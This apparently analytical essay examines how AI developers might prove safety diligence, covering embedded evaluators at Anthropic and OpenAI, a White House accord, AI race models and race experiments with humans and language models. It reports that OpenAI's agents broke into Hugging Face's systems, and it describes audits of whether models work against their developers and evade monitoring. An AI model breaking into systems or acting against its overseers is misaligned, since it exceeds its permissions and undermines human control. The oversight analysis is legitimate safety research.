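The actual decline would probably be steeper, because as more of the careful developers stay silent, customers have less reason to distrust those that do, and the premium for proof shrinks.

The result changes if proof protects existing business. Suppose a developer that offers no proof loses $5 million of business whenever a rival has proved its own care. Then proof is always worth more than $4 million, and every careful developer pays for it no matter how many rivals it has. So the effect of competition depends on whether customers treat proof of safety as a bonus or expect it from every supplier.

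Careful developers may even prefer customers to stay uninformed. *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signalling* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) models competing firms that reveal their quality through their prices. High-quality firms charge more to signal their quality, which softens price competition for everyone. Low-quality firms always do better than they would if customers could see quality. High-quality firms do too, in valuable markets where they make up a large enough share of firms. If that applies to AI, developers in an industry with a high μ might have little interest in paying for audits that would make diligence visible, and could be comfortable with vague ones.

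Competition also makes disclosure riskier, because rivals read whatever a developer publishes. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carried a Reuters investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Sources told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

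Rivalry helped start the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same kind of "employee-like access". This looks like the version of the example in which a developer that stays silent loses business, or at least goodwill. But matching a rival's promise is easy, and the two companies later agreed to quite different terms.

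### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as still off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

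A careless developer would risk a lot by accepting these terms. Evaluators with this much access can see which tests the company skipped, as well as how its finished models behave. They can also report on the company's practices, where a lack of diligence would show up. The right to question redactions partly restores the unravelling argument, because readers can treat a disputed redaction as possible bad news. That inference is limited, since careful developers also have secrets to protect.

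Anthropic offers these terms only to METR so far. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval before publishing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is in that tier. A customer who hears that a company "works with independent evaluators" therefore learns little without knowing the evaluators' tier.

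The team's small size is another weakness. Anthropic compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process, while six people at an AI company would struggle to keep up with the documents. If he is right, the team has a low chance of looking in the right place, which lowers q in the example above however free the team is to publish. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it as the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped other companies would adopt it.

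The two critical documents that METR published about Anthropic on 5 November came from an earlier review, so they are not a test of the October terms. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described that review as separate from the embedded evaluators. Under the review's rules, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

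METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

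The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears more directly on diligence because it checks the company's assessment of its own risks. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and said the report's public version understated how much progress was speeding up.

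Both findings were inconvenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had invited METR to do a review, gave the evaluator data that no customer could see, and didn't stop it from publishing an unflattering conclusion. This is evidence that an evaluator with good access will report bad news. The same review would have been riskier for a careless developer with worse things to hide.

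Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show others how to go faster. He may well be right, and this fits the theory, since in a race the evidence that would best prove a company's claims can also help its rivals most.

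Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. METR takes donations rather than fees, though AI companies give it access and computing credits. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, does charge for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. (What happens when auditors compete for paying clients is a problem of its own.)

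### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI had been under pressure since July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

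Most of the work concerns how OpenAI's models behave. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to contracted help than to an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi called the four evaluators good choices but pointed out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

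This gap is important if the aim is to reveal diligence, because a model can also behave well by luck. Transluce's project comes closest to assessing diligence. It examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, so it is in effect an external audit of part of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff involved. Transluce's staff can read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, which should make it harder for a careless company to appear careful just for those six weeks. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and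 Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The restriction on internal models could matter a great deal, because if the worst problems are in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, Transluce can't publish them while the model stays internal. The committee would still learn of the problems and could act, but customers and rivals would see the same report whether or not the problems existed.

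Transluce will, however, publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. This term is well designed because it puts little burden on a careful developer, which can agree to most requests, but forces a careless one either to let the evaluator see its weak points or to have its refusals published.

Critics focused on the limits on conversations with staff. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive discussion with others who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for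 this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

Information from employees faces a further restriction, since Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule offers some protection, but it is hard to enforce when the finding rests on confidential material.

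Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. They have an obvious grievance, but the terms support their main point. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Even generous access might not be enough if evaluators lack the time to use it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Relying on such work makes evaluators less likely to recognise a problem, even when they have the right files.

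A careless developer could probably accept terms like OpenAI's without much fear, because it would keep control over the scope, the staff and much of the evidence. OpenAI's agreement to the assessments is therefore little evidence that it is either careful or careless. The reports, which will list refusals, will be more informative.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires even less of its signatories. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The signatory companies committed to the four layers of control described earlier, including an external audit.

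A company that ignores the document faces no legal penalty. National Law Review points out that it creates no federal requirement, certification process or agency to supervise compliance. The document also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. President Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him praising the companies for policing themselves.

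Signing therefore placed almost no burden on careful or careless companies. Every company that CBS News names as present at the White House meeting signed, which is consistent with a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of company make the same choice. Customers would learn very little from a signature even if careless companies were slightly more reluctant to sign. For example, if a careful company signs with a probability of 95% and a careless one with a probability of 85%, a customer who initially sees a 60% chance that a company is careful would raise that estimate to only about 63% after it signs.

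A refusal would be more informative in this example, since it lowers the belief to 33%. But this assumes that every company had the same chance to sign, and a company could be missing from the list just because nobody asked it.

Much of the benefit of signing may also go to the whole industry. If the Accord persuades Congress that new laws aren't urgent, every developer gains, including those that didn't sign. Companies would then have a reason to sign even if no customer thought better of them for it.

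The Accord became more concrete in December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

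Deadlines make a promise easier to check. If a company hasn't named an auditor by January, everyone can see that, and the company suffers a small embarrassment it would have avoided without the pledge. But a careless company gives up little by hiring an auditor if it can choose a lenient one and keep the report private.

OpenAI has said that its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access. Since the Accord sets no standard for external audits, a six-week pilot and a resident team with broad publication rights could both qualify. A customer who knows only that both companies comply would miss the most important differences between their audits.

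Supporters can reasonably answer that the Accord was never meant to be a finished system. National Law Review calls its basic structure, which banks and public companies already use, promising, and says that a duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Audit results also go to independent directors, who can overrule a manager in a hurry to launch. The Accord itself suggests that its steps may later become law. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has talked of auditors reporting to boards while officials check compliance and pursue enforcement.

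### Audit terms that a careless developer would refuse

To make the external audit informative, the Accord would need terms that make a careless developer more likely to get a damaging report without making the audit too expensive for careful ones. METR proposed some in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on the auditor's access. Private interviews help an auditor know where to look, and a right to publish conclusions stops the company from suppressing the findings. Letting someone other than the company choose the auditor would help with both.

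Audit terms can be so strict that even careful developers refuse them. In the earlier example of an audit with a $5 million premium and a $10 million loss from a bad report, suppose tougher rules raise a careless developer's chance of a damaging report to 40%, while a careful developer's chance is 5%. If the extra openness leaks trade secrets worth $3 million to rivals, the careful developer still gains $250,000 by accepting, while the careless one loses $5 million. If the leaked secrets are worth $4 million, the careful developer would lose $750,000 and also refuses. Some protection for trade secrets is therefore necessary for the signal to work, even though it also helps careless companies hide their problems.

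Easier ways to protect secrets would reduce this trade-off. Evaluators can work on company devices and wait before moving to a rival, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. An evaluator can also publish its verdict while keeping the evidence confidential, as METR largely had to do in November. Readers must then rely heavily on the evaluator's reputation, so this works best for an organisation that has already published findings its hosts disliked.

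Common terms would also let customers compare companies. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. If all six signatories did the same, readers could see which of them had restricted interviews or kept internal models out of the report. Making strict terms compulsory would go further, because careless companies could no longer avoid the findings. Customers would then learn nothing from a company's acceptance of an audit, since careless companies would have to accept one too.

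## A race in which skipping safety buys speed: two models and two experiments

An audit helps a careful developer only if somebody rewards proven care. In a race, the main reward goes to whoever finishes first, and safety work takes time and computing power. After the Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A rival that skipped these measures would have gained weeks of training and had more computing power available.

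### How the race works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

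A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI first, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to C equally likely. Giving up all safety raises a team's score by 1, so C shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins if C is 10, but it can make up for any gap in capability if C is 0.5.

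Suppose e = 1 and there are two teams, A with a capability of 1.6 and B with 1.0, and both know this. If both were completely safe, A would win by 0.6. But B gets nothing when A wins, so it prefers even a small chance of building a working AI itself. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.8, and B could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. A is sure of winning only if its safety level is 0.6 or lower, because B then can't beat it even with no precautions. A therefore chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

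Lower enmity helps because B then has something to lose. If A leads by Δ in capability, B can win only with a safety level below s_A − Δ, where s_A is A's level. This is worth doing if

s_A − Δ > (1 − e) × s_A.

A can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e without giving B a reason to undercut it. At e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.6 that limit is 1.2, so A can be completely safe.

### What the teams know about capability

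Armstrong and colleagues compared this case of *public information* with two others. Under *private information*, each team knows only its own capability. Under *no information*, teams don't even know their own capability, which could happen if nobody can tell yet which line of research will work.

With private information, a team in a race of n teams chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is half the team's capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they seldom win, so they give up little by making a win more dangerous. A, with its capability of 1.6, chooses 0.8 whatever B's capability turns out to be. Publishing the capabilities could make this race much safer or much more dangerous:

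| B's capability | Disaster risk, public information | Disaster risk, private information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 20% |

A learns that it can be safe and still win if B is far behind, but that any precaution could lose it the race if the two are nearly level. Averaged over all possible capabilities with C = 2, the risk is 42% with public information and 33% with private information.

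With no information, the risk in this race is zero. If one team cut its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 50.5%. But in the half of cases in which it won, its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and they called such knowledge an information hazard. But public information can be more or less dangerous than private information, depending on the other parameters. With e = 0.5 and C = 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

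### More teams

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With C = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With no information, each of n teams has a 1 in n chance of winning, so each new team leaves the others with less to lose by making their own win more dangerous. With public information, the top two teams are likely to be closer together when more teams compete.

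Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e = 0.5 and C = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. With the same enmity and C = 2, it raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

The model leaves out customers and prices, which can change how extra firms affect safety. It also treats a disaster as no worse for a team than getting nothing. A team that feared a disaster more than defeat would take fewer risks than these figures suggest.

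### A race that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the same mathematics could describe two companies. A state's chance of winning is

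1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where its lead is its own score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Higher decisiveness usually raises the risk, because each cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. For example, suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and enmity is 1. Given the model's payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. The risk is zero if m is 2, 67% if m is 6 and 90% if m is 20.

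Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in very decisive races. In the example they plot, the ranking switches at about m = 6. As before, publishing capabilities makes unequal rivals compete less, because they learn how far apart they are, and equal rivals compete harder, because they learn how close they are. In a very decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first, because equal rivals drop almost all precautions. When luck matters more, equal rivals gain much less from each cut to safety, so the worst races are much safer.

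Safety improves more slowly in races with private information as luck becomes more important. A weak state doesn't know whether it is outclassed, so it keeps taking risks, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with unsafe technology.

This matters for AI because governments and companies could choose to share more about what their systems can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Much of AI progress has come from scaling up known methods, which suggests the race is fairly decisive. If that's right, sharing information about capabilities could be harmful while the leading developers are close together and helpful if one is far ahead.

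The later model also allows the loser's technology to cause harm. The winner's safety level counts for a share γ of overall safety, and the loser's counts for the rest. In the two-team race with no information, C = 2, e = 1 and very high decisiveness, the risk is zero when γ is 1. It rises to 50% when γ is 0.5, because each side gets only half the benefit of its own care. A γ below 1 seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time, any of which could cause an accident.

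Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States spent heavily and kept its work secret. These examples show that beliefs about rivals and about the chance of success can change how fast a country moves. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a country can speed up by spending more without dropping precautions.

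### Safety as a choice that rivals must infer

In both models, the information cases differ in what teams know about capability. In every case, each team chooses its safety level without seeing its rival's. It predicts the rival's choice from the rival's incentives, and in equilibrium the prediction is correct. All teams have the same preferences, so there are no careful or careless types, and μ, the share of careful developers, has no role.

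A small extension, which is in neither paper, covers a team that is unsure how careful its rival is. In the two-team race with no information, C = 2 and e = 1, both teams would normally be completely safe. If one team instead believes that its rival is completely safe with probability μ and otherwise takes no precautions, its best safety level is 0.94 when μ is 0.6, 0.80 when μ is 0.2 and 0.67 when μ is 0. If each team wrongly believes that the other takes no precautions, both choose 0.67 and the chance of a disaster is 33%, when it would have been zero if they had trusted each other.

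Making safety visible wouldn't always help. In the first example, A chose a safety level of 0.6 and the risk was 40%. If A instead publicly committed to 0.8, B would cut its own level to just under 0.2 and win, raising the risk to just over 80%. Proof of care can attract customers in a market, but in a single race against a hostile rival it also lets the rival work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. Visible safety is more useful when a race has many rounds and a developer can respond to a rival's neglect by cutting its own safety in later rounds.

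### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race with many rounds. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that was racing against one other, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1.0 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount in experimental currency, with 100 units worth £2:

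| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

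Players have a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than their rival, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins. With a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of a setback is under 7%, and the player earns about 103 units on average. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they tie again and earn only about 27 units each on average.

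The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups, though the researchers had expected a lower rate in the 90% group. People's attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe, as the researchers had expected it would. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

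The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When the analysis allowed each pair of players to have its own general tendency to take risks, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

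The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new players.

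### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the race and compared them with the human players. Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on this study. In two-player races, the seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds:

| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
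| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was of little use in predicting its choices. For humans and Claude Sonnet 5, that move was the most useful of the five predictors that Pham and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies of the model therefore made the same moves, which made them seem to respond to each other even though the risk level was enough to explain the match.

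Falling behind also had mixed effects. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when the researchers told it that its company's executive was fond of risk, possibly because a model that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

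Adding players had no consistent effect either. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures are a poor test of the prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test by Pham and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Among the models tested with different wordings, describing the executive in the instructions as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence about how particular models respond to particular instructions than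 about how AI companies behave.

### Why the experiments say little about hidden diligence

In both experiments, players could see each other's moves from past rounds but not the current one, so they learned of a careless move with certainty one round later. AI developers might not learn of a rival's carelessness for months, if at all. The experiments therefore show how players respond to carelessness they can see, but not whether people would take more or less care if it were hidden.

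Hiding past moves could make players more careful or less. Players who can't see a careless move can't copy it, so carelessness might spread less. But they also can't reward a careful rival, and they might assume that rivals are being careless, like the suspicious teams in the extension above. A useful follow-up would hide both moves and progress, because progress reveals moves in this game. A player who advances 1.5 steps must have chosen Unsafe. A real developer might move fast because it has better researchers or more chips, so rivals can't tell from its speed alone that it skipped safety work.

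### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Some of these now take rivals' safeguards into account. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

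OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the framework's highest level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so the clause may soon change.

The need for confirmation is a strength, because suspicion alone can't justify weaker safeguards. The promise to stay ahead of the other developer should also prevent an endless downward spiral. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 90 on an invented scale and a careless rival's are at 50. OpenAI and a third developer with the same clause could each drop to 51, but neither could go below 50 unless the careless rival did so first. One careless developer could still pull the whole industry down close to its own level.

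These conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI would have to compare its safeguards with those of a rival whose diligence it can't fully see, at a time when it would benefit from concluding that the rival is careless. The condition about overall risk is easiest to defend when the danger is misuse, because one more model with weak filters may add little risk if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. The condition is much harder to defend when the danger is a system acting against its developer's wishes, because each poorly monitored system is a separate source of accidents.

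Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Under its old policy, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic employee pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

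Anthropic's argument is strongest if a company that pauses would lose its influence over the race and is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. A careless developer could make the same argument about itself, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either was right.

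## How the number of developers changes the split between speed and safety

In the race models above, each new team brought its own capability and took nothing from the others. A real entrant may have to compete with existing developers for engineers and chips. Whether its entry makes the race more dangerous depends partly on the capability it adds and the resources it takes from existing developers. Economists who modelled the AI race in 2026 made different assumptions about this.

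### Dividing one pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

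An invented model with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. Each of N firms has resources R, and firm i puts a share x_i of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of x_i × R per year, and if it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability x_i. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. With a discount rate of r, firm i's expected payoff is

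R × [x_i(1 − x_i) − Σx_j²] / (r + R × Σx_j),

where the sums cover all firms, including i. The first term in the square brackets is the firm's hope of winning the prize, and the second is its exposure to catastrophes from any firm. The denominator reflects how long everyone has to wait.

Suppose a single firm doesn't mind waiting and puts 10% of its resources into speed. Raising this to 11% would lower its payoff from 0.80 to 0.78, because it would have won anyway and the change only makes its AGI more dangerous. Now suppose there are two such firms, both at 10%. If one raises its share to 11%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4% and its payoff rises from 0.350 to 0.361. The added danger also affects its rival, which has the same reason to speed up.

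The next table assumes a discount rate of 5% a year and a pool that would produce AGI in two years on average if all of it went into speed. Firms share the pool equally.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI (years) | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if every firm had ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.8 | 0.71 | 6.1% |
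| 2 | 22.1% | 9.0 | 0.17 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 8.0 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 7.6 | −0.08 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 7.3 | −0.13 | 28.4% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms all keep racing even though each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. This happens with more than three firms. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In the five-firm example, AGI's arrival is worth −0.13 to a firm in the race and about −0.27 to one that has left it.

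In this example, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of a catastrophe to a firm. If the value and the cost are equal, the critical number is 3. If the cost is ten times the value, it falls to 2.1, so even three firms would race towards an outcome they would rather avoid.

The last column of the table shows why giving firms more resources can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. A firm with few rivals expects to gain from AGI, so it is impatient and puts extra effort into speed. With ten times the resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, and the firm can spend a larger share on safety. When there are many firms, the average firm expects to lose from AGI, so each holds back a little to postpone it. With more resources, holding back buys less delay, so firms concentrate on beating their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal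 at their critical market size, though AGI comes sooner on both sides of it.

When there are few developers, limiting their access to computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

### A model in which two rivals are the most dangerous number

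*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. Each developer chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. In this model, going from one developer to two creates the danger, but adding more makes developers less reckless.

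A developer's temptation to loosen its restrictions a little further is proportional to

α × π × (N − 1) / (N × (N + π)),

where π is the value of winning relative to a catastrophe that costs 1, and α is the decisiveness of the contest. If π is 0.5 and α is 1, the expression is 0.100 for two developers, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. More rivals make it less likely that a small advantage will change who wins. But if π is 3, it is 0.300 for two developers and 0.333 for three. Two is the most dangerous number in this formula only if developers value winning less than they fear a catastrophe.

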